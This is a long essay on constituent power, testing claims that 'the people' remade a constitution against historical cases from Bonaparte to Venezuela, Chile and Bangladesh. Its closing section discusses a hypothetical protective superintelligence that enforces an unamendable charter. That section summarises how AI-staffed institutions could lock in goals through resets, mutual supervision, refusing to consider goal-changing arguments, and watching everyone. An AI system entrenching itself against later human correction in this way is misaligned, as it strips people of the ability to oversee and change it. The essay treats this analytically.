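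The constitution named Bonaparte as First Consul, so voters could not accept it without accepting him. Citizens voted by signing open registers, and the government put the constitution into force on 25 December without waiting for the result. The chronology in Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *On 18 Pluvôise Year VIII, results of the plebiscite are published* dates the announcement of the result to 7 February 1800. The official figures were 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against.

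In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois compared these figures with the surviving records and found only about 1.5 million yes votes. Officials under Lucien Bonaparte, Napoleon's brother and minister of the interior, had added about 900,000 votes to the returns from the departments. They had also credited the armed forces with some 500,000 more, most of which nobody had cast.

Napoleon would have won without the fraud, but an honest count would have fallen below the 1.8 million votes that approved the constitution of 1793 and shown that most eligible men had not voted for him. Leaders who base their whole claim to power on popular support have a reason to inflate turnout even when they are sure they will win.

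### Louis-Napoleon in 1851

Napoleon's nephew, Louis-Napoleon, had a better claim to popular support. He won the presidency in December 1848 with about three-quarters of the votes, in an election open to all adult men. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. In July 1851 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 to revise it, short of the three-quarters majority required.

The Assembly had also given Louis-Napoleon a grievance to exploit. In May 1850 it had passed a law that took the vote from about three million men, nearly a third of the electorate, mainly by tightening the residence requirement. His own ministers had introduced the law, but in the autumn of 1851 he demanded its repeal, and the Assembly refused. He had private motives as well. Macmillan's textbook *France's Second Republic* notes that he had hoped the deputies would vote money to pay his debts.

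Before dawn on 2 December 1851, soldiers arrested leading deputies. Posters announced that the president had dissolved the Assembly, restored universal male suffrage and called on the people to vote. More than 200 deputies met in a Paris town hall and unanimously stripped him of his authority. In their decree, reprinted in a text from the time at Dickens Journals Online, they told citizens not to obey him and summoned the high court to try him. The constitution made dissolving the Assembly treason. Troops arrested these deputies too, and the army then killed several hundred people in Paris and put down risings in the provinces.

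The ballot asked voters to keep Louis-Napoleon in office and to delegate to him the power to write a constitution along the lines he had announced. According to the official count, 7,439,216 agreed and 640,737 did not. More than a third of the departments were under martial law. The police had arrested thousands of opponents, and officials handed out printed yes ballots.

Soldiers voted first, in open registers. On 20 December The Spectator reported that three-quarters of one regiment had voted no and that there was talk of disbanding it. Even if the story was false, a soldier who heard it had a good reason to vote yes.

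Louis-Napoleon might well have won a fair vote. But the Assembly's leaders were under arrest, the army obeyed the president, and nobody had explained what would happen if voters said no, so they had to choose between him and an unknown alternative. He issued his constitution in January 1852 without putting the text to a vote. Archontology records that his senate voted on 7 November to restore the empire. Officially, 97% approved in the plebiscite that followed, and he formally became emperor on the first anniversary of the coup.

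### Venezuela in 1999: the court opens the way

Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed military coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote after promising a constituent assembly. Two parties had dominated the country since 1958, and their leaders in Congress picked the senior judges and election officials. The parties' combined support fell from 93% in 1988 to 11% in 1998, according to Brewer-Carías's *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development*. Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer, admits that the old system needed reform, which carries some weight because he sat in the assembly as an opponent of Chávez.

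Venezuela's 1961 constitution provided two ways to change it, both through Congress and neither involving a constituent assembly. Private associations asked the Supreme Court whether voters could call an assembly without a constitutional amendment. On 19 January 1999 the judges ruled that the government could consult voters on the question, because an ordinary law allowed referendums on matters of special national importance. They reasoned that delegating a power does not exhaust it, so the people could still act directly on matters they had not delegated.

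Brewer-Carías (2007) points out in *La configuración judicial del proceso constituyente en Venezuela de 1999* that the judges had answered only half the question, leaving undecided whether the constitution had to provide for an assembly before one could meet. They wrote that the voters' decision would take effect only through the ordinary procedures of existing law, which he takes to mean an amendment. Their reasoning also did not support an assembly outside the constitution, since the constitution had expressly assigned its own reform to Congress and a final referendum.

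Newspapers reported that the court had cleared the way. On 2 February, Chávez took his oath on what he called a "moribund" constitution and decreed a referendum. His decree cited the January rulings as proof that the constituent power could transform the constitutional order at any time.

The Italian jurist Pace (1999), in *Muerte de una Constitución*, calls the January ruling legally wrong but doesn't think the judges were helping Chávez. Congress had chosen them, and they later publicly demanded that he stop his attacks on the court. Most politicians agreed on having an assembly and disagreed only about how to create it. Pace suspects that the judges feared losing their own legitimacy if they opposed both sides.

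The court did resist Chávez's next step, a second referendum question that would have let him set the rules for electing the assembly. The judges struck it down in March because it amounted to a vote of confidence in him, and the electoral council replaced it with a question about published rules that were based on his proposal. In the title of its press release, the court declared that the assembly could not eliminate any constituted power (Corte Suprema de Justicia, *Asamblea Nacional Constituyente no puede eliminar ningun poder constituido*, 1999).

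On 25 April, 92% of those who answered the first question voted for an assembly. Pace records that 62% of the electorate stayed away and that the rules set no minimum turnout. On his figures, about a third of registered voters voted yes.

### From 66% of the votes to 94% of the seats

The assembly had 131 members. Voters in each state could choose as many candidates as the state had seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. If 65 of 100 voters in a ten-seat state all choose the same ten candidates, each of those candidates gets 65 votes. No rival can get more than 35, so the majority wins every seat.

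In the election of 25 July, Chávez's candidates won 65.8% of the votes and 94% of the seats, by Brewer-Carías's count. A proportional system would have given them about 84 of the 128 general seats (three more were reserved for indigenous peoples). Chávez would still have controlled the assembly, but a third of its members could have argued against him and forced him to bargain over at least some of the text.

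Brewer-Carías calls the electoral system a ruse. In *Observing Political Change in Venezuela*, their report for the Carter Center's observer mission, Neuman and McCoy (2001) describe its effect as unintended and also blame the opposition. Chávez's coalition limited its number of candidates and gave supporters a crib sheet with the official names. The opposition ran far too many candidates, so it won only six seats with about 38% of the votes.

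The contest for the 24 national seats supports Neuman and McCoy. Each voter could mark ten names. Chávez backed twenty candidates, recommending ten to voters in the east of the country and ten to voters in the west. If his supporters were split evenly between the two regions, each of his candidates would have received votes from about 33% of those who took part. An opposition with 35% could have won ten seats by agreeing on ten names, but the actual opposition won four.

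### The assembly starts to govern

The referendum had authorised the assembly to design a new legal order. In August the assembly declared itself an original power to which every other public body was subordinate. According to Human Rights Watch, it declared a political emergency on 12 August. The assembly set up a commission that could dismiss judges, including those of the Supreme Court, and restricted the work of Congress, which voters had elected only nine months earlier. Members of the two bodies came to blows. The assembly also considered suspending governors and mayors, but dropped the idea after criticism at home and abroad.

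A narrow majority of the Supreme Court accepted the assembly's authority to restructure the courts. The chief justice, Cecilia Sosa, resigned on 24 August and said the court had committed suicide to avoid assassination. In October the judges upheld the assembly's acts against the other branches, contradicting their rulings from that spring. Two months later the assembly removed nearly all of the judges.

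The drafting was hurried. Twenty commissions wrote their sections in less than a month, and the full assembly debated the text for 22 days. On 15 December voters approved it by 3,301,475 to 1,298,105, according to IFES, an organisation that tracks elections. Turnout was about 44%, so roughly three in ten registered voters voted for it. The new constitution lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. Neuman and McCoy calculated that Chávez could now stay in office for 13 years.

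The strongest evidence of a seizure comes from the week after the vote. Under the new constitution, committees that included members of civil society were to nominate senior judges and election officials. On 20 December the assembly bypassed this procedure and appointed the new supreme tribunal, the attorney general and the electoral council. It also abolished Congress and chose a small commission to make laws in the meantime. The government called the appointments temporary, but Neuman and McCoy report that temporary appointees still held the posts in December 2000. When opponents challenged the arrangement, the new tribunal upheld the decree that had created it.

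Casal (2010), in *Proceso constituyente, Constitución y justicia constitucional*, also treats this transitional regime as important for understanding how Venezuela's institutions later developed. Chávez won real majorities in 1999, and nobody has shown that fraud changed the results. But voters had never approved the transitional regime, which gave his allies control of the bodies that would judge later disputes.

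### The assembly of 2017

Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, used the method without a majority. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature in December 2015, and the supreme tribunal, full of the government's allies, blocked most of what the legislature did. On 1 May 2017 Maduro called a constituent assembly by decree.

Venezuela's 1999 constitution gave the people the power to call a constituent assembly and gave the president the power to take the initiative. Opponents concluded that the president could propose an assembly but had to ask the voters first, as Chávez had done. The tribunal ruled that he did not have to ask them.

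The election rules were more lopsided than in 1999. Of 545 seats, 364 went to municipalities, nearly all of which got one regardless of population. Maracaibo, with more than a million inhabitants, got two. Another 173 seats went to groups such as workers, students and pensioners, whose membership lists the authorities controlled, and eight went to indigenous peoples. The opposition boycotted the election, so government supporters were certain to win.

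That left turnout as the only measure of support. On 16 July the opposition held an unofficial vote against the plan and reported more than seven million participants, which gave the government a rival total to beat, as in 1800. The opposition's number is hard to verify because the organisers burned the voter lists to protect people from reprisals. After the election of 30 July, the electoral council announced a turnout of 8,089,320, or 41.5%. Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said three days later that the true figure was at least a million lower, and opposition leaders put turnout at about 2.5 million.

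In August the assembly dismissed the attorney general, who had opposed it, and took over lawmaking from the elected legislature. It lasted until the end of 2020 without producing a constitution.

### Tunisia without an assembly

Kais Saied, elected president of Tunisia in 2019 with 73% of the vote, claimed to be rescuing the people from a corrupt and deadlocked parliament. On 25 July 2021 he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and large crowds celebrated. He cited an emergency article of the 2014 constitution, but that article required parliament to remain in session. The constitutional court that should have reviewed his decision did not exist, because politicians had never agreed on its members.

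Saied then ruled by decree, dissolved the council that protected judges' independence and appointed a new election commission. He also had a new constitution drafted without holding an election to choose its drafters. The head of his drafting committee disowned the published text, saying it was dangerously different from the committee's version. On 25 July 2022 about 95% of those voting approved it, on a turnout of roughly 30%. The referendum had no minimum turnout, most parties had boycotted it, and Saied had not said what would happen if voters rejected the constitution.

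### Why constituent power lends itself to this

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argues in *What Is Populism?* (2016) that populists claim that they alone represent the people. Because the claim is moral, evidence can hardly disprove it. A populist who loses an election can say that a silent majority supported him or that the elites cheated, and if half the country opposes him, he can say that half does not belong to the real people. Müller adds that populists like referendums because they already claim to know what the people want and need voters only to ratify it.

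Constituent power gives leaders who claim to speak for the people a legal vocabulary. A company can contradict a director who misstates its decisions, because its rules show who may speak for it and how it decides. A people acting outside its constitution has no such rules, so those who disagree with the leader can only claim to speak for the people themselves, and he can call them another faction. Members of Venezuela's constituent assembly wrote the preamble to the 1999 constitution, published as Asamblea Nacional Constituyente's *Constitución*, which describes the people as exercising their original power, with the assembly representing it.

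Sieyès's claim that any procedure is adequate helped the Venezuelan assembly, just as it would help the junta in Guinea-Bissau. Chávez's critics pointed to the questions that voters had answered in April, and the assembly replied that an original power has no limits. But Sieyès also limited his extraordinary representatives to a single task, which did not include governing. By that standard, the assembly exceeded its mandate as soon as it began to dismiss judges. Under his theory this was an abuse, but nobody inside the state had the authority to stop it.

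Pace thinks monarchs, charismatic leaders and factions have always exercised constituent power, while the people only accept or reject the result. His account fits France and Venezuela well, but Massachusetts is a counterexample, because its towns demanded a convention and debated the draft it produced.

A faction can also seize power without invoking the theory of constituent power. David Landau, a law professor, coined the term *abusive constitutionalism* in 2013 for using constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic. His examples include Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won about 53% of the votes and 68% of the seats in 2010. This gave it the two-thirds needed to replace the constitution lawfully, and it did so the next year without a referendum. Insisting on the existing amendment procedure would therefore not have stopped Orbán, although it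 would have stopped Maduro. Landau warns that each change may look harmless when a respectable democracy has a similar rule, and that the danger comes from combining them.

### Guizot and the use of legality

Defenders of constituent power can reply that people in office also use the law to shut out majorities. Their best example is François Guizot, the leading minister in France from 1840, who had reasons to fear appeals to the people. In his *Speech of February 20, 1831*, he recalled that the Empire had restored order but could not found a lasting government. Kalyvas quotes a December 1830 remark in which Guizot compared constituent power to a poison.

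Guizot made his famous attack on constituent power in August 1842. The heir to the throne had died in a carriage accident, leaving a small son, and parliament was debating who should be regent. Some deputies on the left argued that only the nation could decide, much as Sieyès had argued about George III. Guizot answered that the king and the two chambers were the nation's only legitimate organs.

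At the time, only men who paid at least 200 francs a year in direct taxes could vote, fewer than 250,000 in a country of about 35 million. Guizot refused to extend the vote, and by his doctrine nobody else could lawfully do so. His own regime had broken that rule in August 1830, when, after a revolution in Paris, 219 deputies in a chamber of 430 revised the constitution and offered the crown to Louis-Philippe without consulting the voters.

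The reply is a good one, because a rule that change must go through existing institutions protects whoever controls them. Rhode Island's landowners knew this, and Venezuela's old parties had resisted reform for years. But a grievance about the right to vote justifies only the changes needed to remedy it. Louis-Napoleon could have restored the suffrage and let the enlarged electorate choose a new Assembly, but he instead asked it for the power to write a constitution.

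Guizot's refusal also made such a leader more likely. In February 1848 crowds in Paris brought down his government and the monarchy. The new republic gave the vote to about nine million men. They had little experience of national elections, and many had heard of only one presidential candidate, Louis-Napoleon, whom they elected in December.

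## How can a decision of the people be told from a seizure of power?

A faction's complaint about the old order can be true, as Louis-Napoleon's and Chávez's partly were, without giving the faction any right to replace that order in the people's name. Observers learn more from how the replacement happens. Theorists and constitution-makers have proposed judging it by how many people took part, whether opponents helped to set the rules, whether the drafters were separate from the government, whether people voted more than once, whether they could have refused, and whether the drafters stayed out of the offices they created. Any of these tests can misclassify a seizure as a genuine decision, or the reverse.

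### What each test can miss

The easiest test is to count participants. A constitution that millions of people debated and voted on is more plausibly the people's decision than one a committee wrote in secret. But the count may be false, as it was in Bonaparte's plebiscite of 1800, and even an accurate count doesn't show that the participants influenced the outcome.

Opponents' agreement to the rules, such as the electoral system, the majority needed to approve a text and the choice of people to count the votes, is harder to fake. Opponents who could block the rules would hardly have accepted Venezuela's 1999 electoral system. But opponents may be defending an unjust advantage, as Rhode Island's landowners were.

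One test is whether the body drafting the constitution also governs, since a body without governing powers cannot dismiss judges or close a legislature while it writes. Venezuela's assembly failed this test within weeks. But the test is imperfect. A president can leave the drafting to a separate committee and then change its text, as Saied did in Tunisia. India's constituent assembly also served as the country's legislature, yet few people regard its constitution as the result of a seizure of power.

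Ackerman wants a movement to win repeatedly over several years, which gives voters time to change their minds. Repeated votes are useful only if the later ones could go the other way. Louis-Napoleon won three national votes in four years, but he had arrested the opposition's leaders before the second, so the last two added little evidence of what the people wanted. Requiring repeated votes also helps whoever benefits from the existing order, because each extra round prolongs that order.

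Voters have a real chance to refuse a constitution only if opponents are free to campaign, ballots are secret, someone outside the government checks the count, and people know what will happen if they vote no. Approval alone is weak evidence that they had this chance. Zachary Elkins and Alexander Hudson found that the vast majority of referendums on new constitutions succeed, often with low turnout and in countries that are not very democratic. Even in a fair referendum, voters usually have to accept or reject the whole text, so a clause most people dislike can pass along with others they want.

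Sieyès wanted to keep drafters out of the legislature they designed. The French National Assembly adopted a similar rule in May 1791, barring its members from the next legislature. As a result, nobody who had written the constitution sat in the first legislature that had to make it work, and the constitution collapsed within a year. Such a rule also doesn't stop drafters from serving somebody else. A president could choose drafters who write him a longer term and then retire without having gained an office themselves.

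### Arato's stages and South Africa

Somebody has to set the rules before anyone can apply these tests to the result. The political theorist Andrew Arato thinks the danger begins when one body claims to hold the people's whole constituent power. He recommends making a constitution in stages, a method he calls post-sovereign constitution making. Unelected negotiators from the old regime and its opposition first agree on an interim constitution. Voters then elect an assembly under it, and the assembly writes the final constitution within the interim one's limits, which a court enforces.

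South Africa is his main example. Under apartheid, the Black majority could not vote for the national parliament. By September 1992, as South African History Online recounts, President F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, who led the African National Congress (ANC), had agreed on an elected interim government of national unity and a transitional parliament that would write the new constitution. More than twenty parties and other groups negotiated the details in 1993. The old parliament then enacted the interim constitution they had negotiated, so the change was legal.

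South Africa's interim constitution contained 34 principles that the final text had to respect and that no one could amend. In April 1994 the ANC won about 63% of the vote in the first election open to all adults. The two houses of the new parliament sat together as a Constitutional Assembly, which needed a two-thirds majority to adopt a text, so the ANC could not write the constitution alone. The Assembly adopted one in May 1996, but in September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it. The judges found, among other faults, that it gave the provinces too little power and did not protect the bill of rights well enough from amendment. The Assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December.

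South Africa fails several of the tests. The drafters also made ordinary laws, they could keep their seats under the constitution they wrote, and no referendum approved it. The mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party walked out of the Assembly in 1995. But no faction controlled both the rules and the text, and an independent court sent the majority's draft back for revision. These facts are good evidence against a seizure, though they wouldn't show up in a count of the tests South Africa passed.

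Arato's method has a weakness in its first stage, because nobody elected the negotiators of 1993. They wrote principles that a freely elected assembly could not change, and Sieyès would have asked who gave them the right. Arato can reply that the first stage always lacks full authority, so it is better to admit this and include many parties than to let one of them pretend to be the people. This is a good reply when each side can block the other, but it gives less guidance when one side has won outright and sees no need to negotiate.

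The interim rules also have to be hard for the winner to change. Hungary's parties negotiated a heavily revised constitution in 1989 and called it temporary, but never agreed on a permanent one. A rule adopted in 1995 required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. Viktor Orbán's party had only two-thirds of the seats in 2010, but that was enough to repeal the rule. In South Africa, no majority could have changed the 34 principles.

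### Does public participation lead to democracy?

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They divided each process into drafting, debating and ratifying. Their 2017 book calls the first stage convening, which is a better name because it covers how the drafters were chosen. They scored each stage 0 if leaders controlled it behind closed doors, 1 if control was mixed, and 2 if the public had real opportunities to shape it. The total for a process could range from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.5.

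They then compared these scores with each country's later rating on Polity, a scale of democracy from −10 to +10. They controlled for earlier democracy, wealth, population, ethnic diversity, foreign aid, natural resources and region. Each additional point for participation was associated with a Polity rating 1.2 points higher in the first three years and 1.7 points higher in years four to six.

Most of this association came from the beginning of the process. When the researchers separated the stages, more open drafting was associated with a Polity rating 2.2 points higher in the first three years and 3.2 points higher in the next three. Open debate made a statistically significant difference in none of their six models, and open ratification made one in only a single model. Democracy improved in 82% of the cases with open drafting, but in 45% of those that consulted the public widely only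 at later stages. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that a referendum is unlikely to make up for a closed start. They were arguing against Jon Elster, who thinks that ratification by voters after a national debate matters more than their direct input into the draft.

Only 17 of the constitutions had open drafting, so the 82% represents about 14 cases. Because some data were missing, the main models included at most 78 constitutions. The researchers checked that no single case drove the result, but classifying a few differently might still change it.

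Their critics dispute the classification. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) point out in a working paper, *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, that a process could count as open at the first stage just because voters had freely elected the drafters. Bulgarians elected an assembly for their 1991 constitution but had no direct part in drafting or approving it. If such cases produce the result, it may show the value of competition between parties more than the value of direct participation.

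The article that followed, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, tests this explanation on constitutions from 1900 to 2015. It calls a process plural if at least two independent political forces had to agree before the constitution could pass. The outcome is an index of liberal democracy from 0 to 1, which rates civil liberties, the courts and other limits on the executive. The study compares the ten years before each process with the ten years after it, and asks whether plural processes led to a larger improvement. The article's *Online Appendix* gives the averages:

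| | Processes | Ten years before | Ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural approval | 71 | 0.234 | 0.503 | +0.269 |
| One force in control | 57 | 0.208 | 0.319 | +0.111 |

Plural processes therefore improved by an extra 0.158. The advantage shrinks to 0.065 but remains statistically significant in a model that also controls for wealth, civil society and how competitive elections were. Neither public consultation nor referendums made a significant difference. Approval by three or more forces was no better than approval by two.

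In the working paper, the advantage was also clear for only the first four to six years, depending on the model. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer explain that parties keep to a constitutional bargain while each is strong enough to defend it, but a party that later becomes dominant can break it. A plural agreement may therefore show that no faction has seized power so far, but it does not rule out a later seizure.

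The two research teams sometimes judge the same constitution differently. Eisenstadt and colleagues cite Ecuador's 2008 constitution as an example of open drafting because indigenous people participated extensively. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer list it among those whose drafting the executive or a single party controlled. Both can be right, since a president's party may hold a majority in an assembly that listens to many people. A constitution drafted that way can meet a standard based on participation and still fail one based on the role of the opposition.

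The same list of constitutions written under one-sided control includes Venezuela's from 1999 and Ireland's from 1937. De Valera's party dominated the drafting in Ireland, but the country remained a democracy and his party lost power in the 1948 election. An observer who relied only on plural approval would have treated the two constitutions alike.

In later work from the first team, *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019), Eisenstadt and Maboudi give more weight to opponents. They argue that democracy improves when the process includes a wide range of groups, even if few individuals take part, and cite Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014. Tunisia's improvement did not last. Saied suspended parliament seven years later, which fits the finding that the benefits of a broad agreement fade.

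### What happens to the public's suggestions

If a constitution comes from the people, some of what they say should reach the text. Hudson compared public submissions with the final constitutions of Brazil, South Africa and Iceland for his book *The Veil of Participation*. He explains in *Author Interview* that strong parties rarely adopt the public's suggestions because they have already decided what they want, while weaker parties are more responsive. His earlier dissertation, *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, concludes that participation has little effect on the text in almost all cases.

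South Africa had a strong party and a famous consultation, which South African History Online describes as second in extent only to the 1994 election. In *The Impact of Public Participation*, a set of early research slides, Hudson (2015) counts 15,292 submissions in South Africa and 72,719 in Brazil. Nearly 20 million South Africans had voted in 1994, so even if the drafters had adopted every suggestion, they would have followed a tiny, self-selected part of the electorate.

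Consultation can still help people learn what is in the draft, and they may notice when officials later break it. But it is a weak test of whether the people authored the constitution, and governments of every kind can pass it. Martin (2025) finds that 40.3% of the constitutions written between 1974 and 2021 involved public consultation, in dictatorships as well as democracies.

### Cause, or sign of good intentions?

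A leader who wants democracy is more likely to invite the public into constitution-making, and might have governed democratically anyway. Eisenstadt and colleagues accept that the few processes with open drafting tend to involve more serious democrats. They tried to address this with national strikes, which they used as an outside source of pressure on governments to open the process. Their method works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through constitution-making. That is doubtful, because a labour movement that can stop the economy can also resist a president in other ways.

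They also checked whether countries that write new constitutions differ from those that don't in a way that distorts the result, and found no significant evidence that they do. This check does not explain why some of these countries chose an open process and others a closed one.

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer compare countries before and after a new constitution, which rules out the effects of constant differences between countries, such as geography. It cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happen at the same time as the new constitution. For example, a split in a dictator's party may force several parties to share the drafting and also give the country a livelier democracy. The data also leave out constitutions that began and spent most of their lives under authoritarian rule, and these would include many constitutions from successful seizures of power.

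The openness of the process can help someone detect a seizure of power, whether openness causes democracy or only accompanies good intentions. But it stops being a useful sign once people with bad intentions learn to copy it. If foreign governments and voters trust a constitution because the public was consulted, every junta has a reason to hold consultations, and Martin's figure suggests that many authoritarian rulers already do.

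Both studies also measure democracy after the event, not whether the people themselves decided on the new constitution. A people could freely choose a constitution that gives its president too much power, and one written by a small group of negotiators could work very well. The evidence helps predict how a new order will behave, but it cannot establish whether the people chose it.

### Two refusals in Chile and one in Ecuador

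Chile tested a claim of popular authority twice. After mass protests in 2019, most parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In October 2020, 78% of those voting chose to replace it, and a similar majority wanted a specially elected convention to write the new text.

Chile's constitutional convention did well on several tests. It had 155 members, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats reserved for indigenous peoples. It did not govern, and its members could not stand for elected office until a year after it ended. Nearly a million people signed citizens' proposals. But parties of the right won only 37 seats, fewer than the third they needed to block a clause, so the majority could write the text without them.

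On 4 September 2022, about 62% of Chilean voters rejected the draft constitution. Voting had been voluntary in the election for the convention, and only some 43% of the electorate took part. Voting in the referendum was compulsory and turnout was about 86%, so roughly twice as many people voted on the draft as had voted in the election for the convention that wrote it. A post about Chile on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, published before the country's vote, listed the balance between voters and participants among the problems drafters face. The difference in turnout may have decided the result, although voters also had many objections to the text itself.

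The second attempt went wrong in the opposite direction. Congress appointed experts to write a draft, and the parties agreed on twelve basic principles in advance, rather as in Arato's method. But right-wing parties won about two-thirds of the seats on the elected council, more than the three-fifths they needed to approve changes, and they moved the draft towards their own views. On 17 December 2023, nearly 56% of voters rejected it.

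In each case, a final vote stopped a majority in one assembly from presenting its programme as the people's. Voters could reject a draft without leaving the country ungoverned, because the existing constitution would stay in force, and Congress had made it easier to amend in August 2022. But Chileans still live under a constitution that 78% of voters had wanted to replace, and rejecting a draft does not show that the people adopted the constitution left in force.

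Ecuador held a vote on its president's claim that the people wanted a new constitution before anyone had drafted one. Daniel Noboa won re-election in April 2025 with nearly 56% of the vote and wanted an assembly to replace the 2008 constitution. In September he ordered a referendum on the assembly without first submitting the question to the Constitutional Court, which suspended his decree. He then submitted the question, the judges approved it, and on 16 November nearly 62% of voters rejected the assembly.

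Many of the people who had elected Noboa president evidently did not want him to start a new constitution. If he had controlled the court or treated his election as permission, nobody would have found this out. A government's defeat in a referendum is unusually good evidence that the vote was free, because governments rarely rig votes against themselves. A yes result can still be trustworthy, though, since most honest votes on constitutions also end in a yes.

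### Bangladesh's unfinished claim

Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled the country in August 2024 after a student-led uprising in which her security forces had killed hundreds of people. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over. The constitution did not provide for such a government, but the Supreme Court advised that the president could appoint one. The interim government's claim to reform the constitution therefore rested at first on a popular revolt and a legal opinion rather than a vote.

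A commission spent much of 2025 negotiating with about thirty parties, and about two dozen of them signed the resulting July Charter that October. In November the president issued an order to carry out the charter, citing the people's sovereign will as expressed in the uprising. The order called a referendum for the day of the next parliamentary election. If voters said yes, the new members of parliament would also sit as a council to reform the constitution.

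The referendum passed in February 2026, but on the same day the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which rejects the decree, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Its members took the parliamentary oath but refused to take a second oath as members of the reform council. The party insists on amending the constitution under the existing rules, and it now has enough seats to do so alone.

The process passes some tests quite well. Many parties negotiated the terms, and nearly a third of voters felt able to vote no. But the Awami League, Hasina's party, could not take part in the talks or stand in the election, and the reform council would have had the same members as the legislature. The referendum also put several groups of reforms into one question, so voters could not approve some and reject others. One of these reforms was an upper house in which parties would hold seats in proportion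 to their votes, a plan the Nationalists had formally opposed.

The single question leaves some doubt about whether a majority wanted the upper house. But it gives the Nationalists little reason to ignore the other reforms, many of which they accepted when they signed the charter. A separate vote on the disputed items would settle more than another argument about who had the right to issue the decree.

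### Why most claims that pass a good test may be false

Even a fairly accurate test can mislead if genuine decisions of the people are rare. Suppose leaders claim 1,000 times that the people have remade the constitution, and 100 of these claims are genuine. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of the genuine claims and 20% of the false ones. It will pass 90 genuine claims and 180 false ones, so only a third of the claims that pass are genuine.

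In general, if *p* is the share of all claims that are genuine, *g* the share of genuine claims that pass and *f* the share of false claims that pass, the share of passing claims that are genuine is

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Invented test | Genuine claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of genuine and 20% of false claims | 90 | 180 | 33% |
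| Passes 100% of genuine and 20% of false claims | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Passes 90% of genuine and 2% of false claims | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| Two independent tests, each passing 90% and 20% | 81 | 36 | 69% |

Cutting the proportion of false claims that pass from 20% to 2% raises the share of passing claims that are genuine from 33% to 83%, while recognising every genuine decision barely raises that share. So it makes sense to look for tests that a faction would find hard to pass, even if they are less inspiring than a mass consultation. A president can set up a website for suggestions and give up almost none of his power. He gives up much more if his opponents can block the election rules, or if an electoral commission he does not control counts the votes.

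Requiring a claim to pass two tests also helps, but the 69% figure assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a false claim that passes one is no more likely to pass the other. Real tests are rarely independent. A faction that controls the electoral commission can pass three tests at once by inventing a high turnout, holding a second vote and reporting a believable number of no votes. Tests that depend on different people, such as judges, opposition parties and foreign observers, together give stronger evidence.

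The test's reliability also depends on what share of all claims are genuine. If half of the 1,000 claims were genuine, the original test would pass 450 genuine claims and 100 false ones, so 82% of the claims it passed would be genuine. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably varies with the circumstances, so a claim by a general who has just surrounded parliament deserves more suspicion than one by a legislature that has called a convention to replace it.

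Stricter tests reject more genuine decisions, an effect that the share of passes that are genuine does not measure. In the table, requiring two tests rejects 19 of the 100 genuine decisions instead of 10. Genuine decisions are most likely to be rejected when they come from people the existing order shuts out, because those people have no courts, election officials or seats in parliament to prove their case with. Dorr's supporters in Rhode Island were in this position.

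## Would later generations keep a right to overthrow a protective superintelligence's arrangement?

Under a guardian arrangement, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would protect humanity from catastrophe on terms chosen by the arrangement's founders. No such system exists, and nobody knows how to build one that would reliably keep to its terms. Writers on AI have discussed the idea for more than twenty years because they expect technology to give small groups increasingly destructive power and doubt that governments could monitor all of them.

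Suppose the founders of a protective superintelligence write it a short charter. The charter requires it to stop anyone from building weapons that could kill everyone, creating a rival superintelligence, or settling other planets, where people could do either of the first two things out of its sight. People govern themselves in everything else. The founders allow no amendments. After 120 years, the founders are all dead, the superintelligence has kept to the charter, and 70% of the living want to settle Mars.

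Rhode Island's charter had no amendment procedure either, but its government relied on a militia that might have changed sides. The Mars settlers would face an opponent that didn't rely on forces that could change sides.

### How the founders' terms could last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To keep pursuing the same goals, the institution would have to preserve them, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

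Written rules preserve only part of what their writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either AI systems that had discussed the rules at length with the founders or digital emulations of the founders' brains. The institution could start up a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. It could then more or less ask dead founders what they meant, which Ferrara's constitutional court cannot do. Later generations would know exactly what the founders wanted, but they would have no better reason to obey it.

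Accidents would be unlikely to erase the instructions. If each stored copy of a rule independently had a 1% chance of damage between inspections, the chance that most copies were damaged would be about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

Carrying out the goals is harder, because human officials have their own ambitions and their successors have different ideas. An institution staffed by AI systems could test each system in simulated crises, reset it often to a state that had passed the tests, and have other copies supervise it. The institution could also keep its systems from considering any argument that seemed to change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues note that an extreme version of this policy would halt progress in philosophy. It would also keep the guardian loyal to its founders by preventing it from considering their descendants' arguments.

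As for disruption, many governments have fallen because their soldiers joined a rebellion or stood aside. David Hume observed in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A government whose soldiers, police and engineers were all loyal AI systems would no longer depend on opinion. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that it would have the resources to watch everyone constantly, though they think it would probably have to control much less. The three bans in the invented charter come from their list of what such a government might need to prevent.

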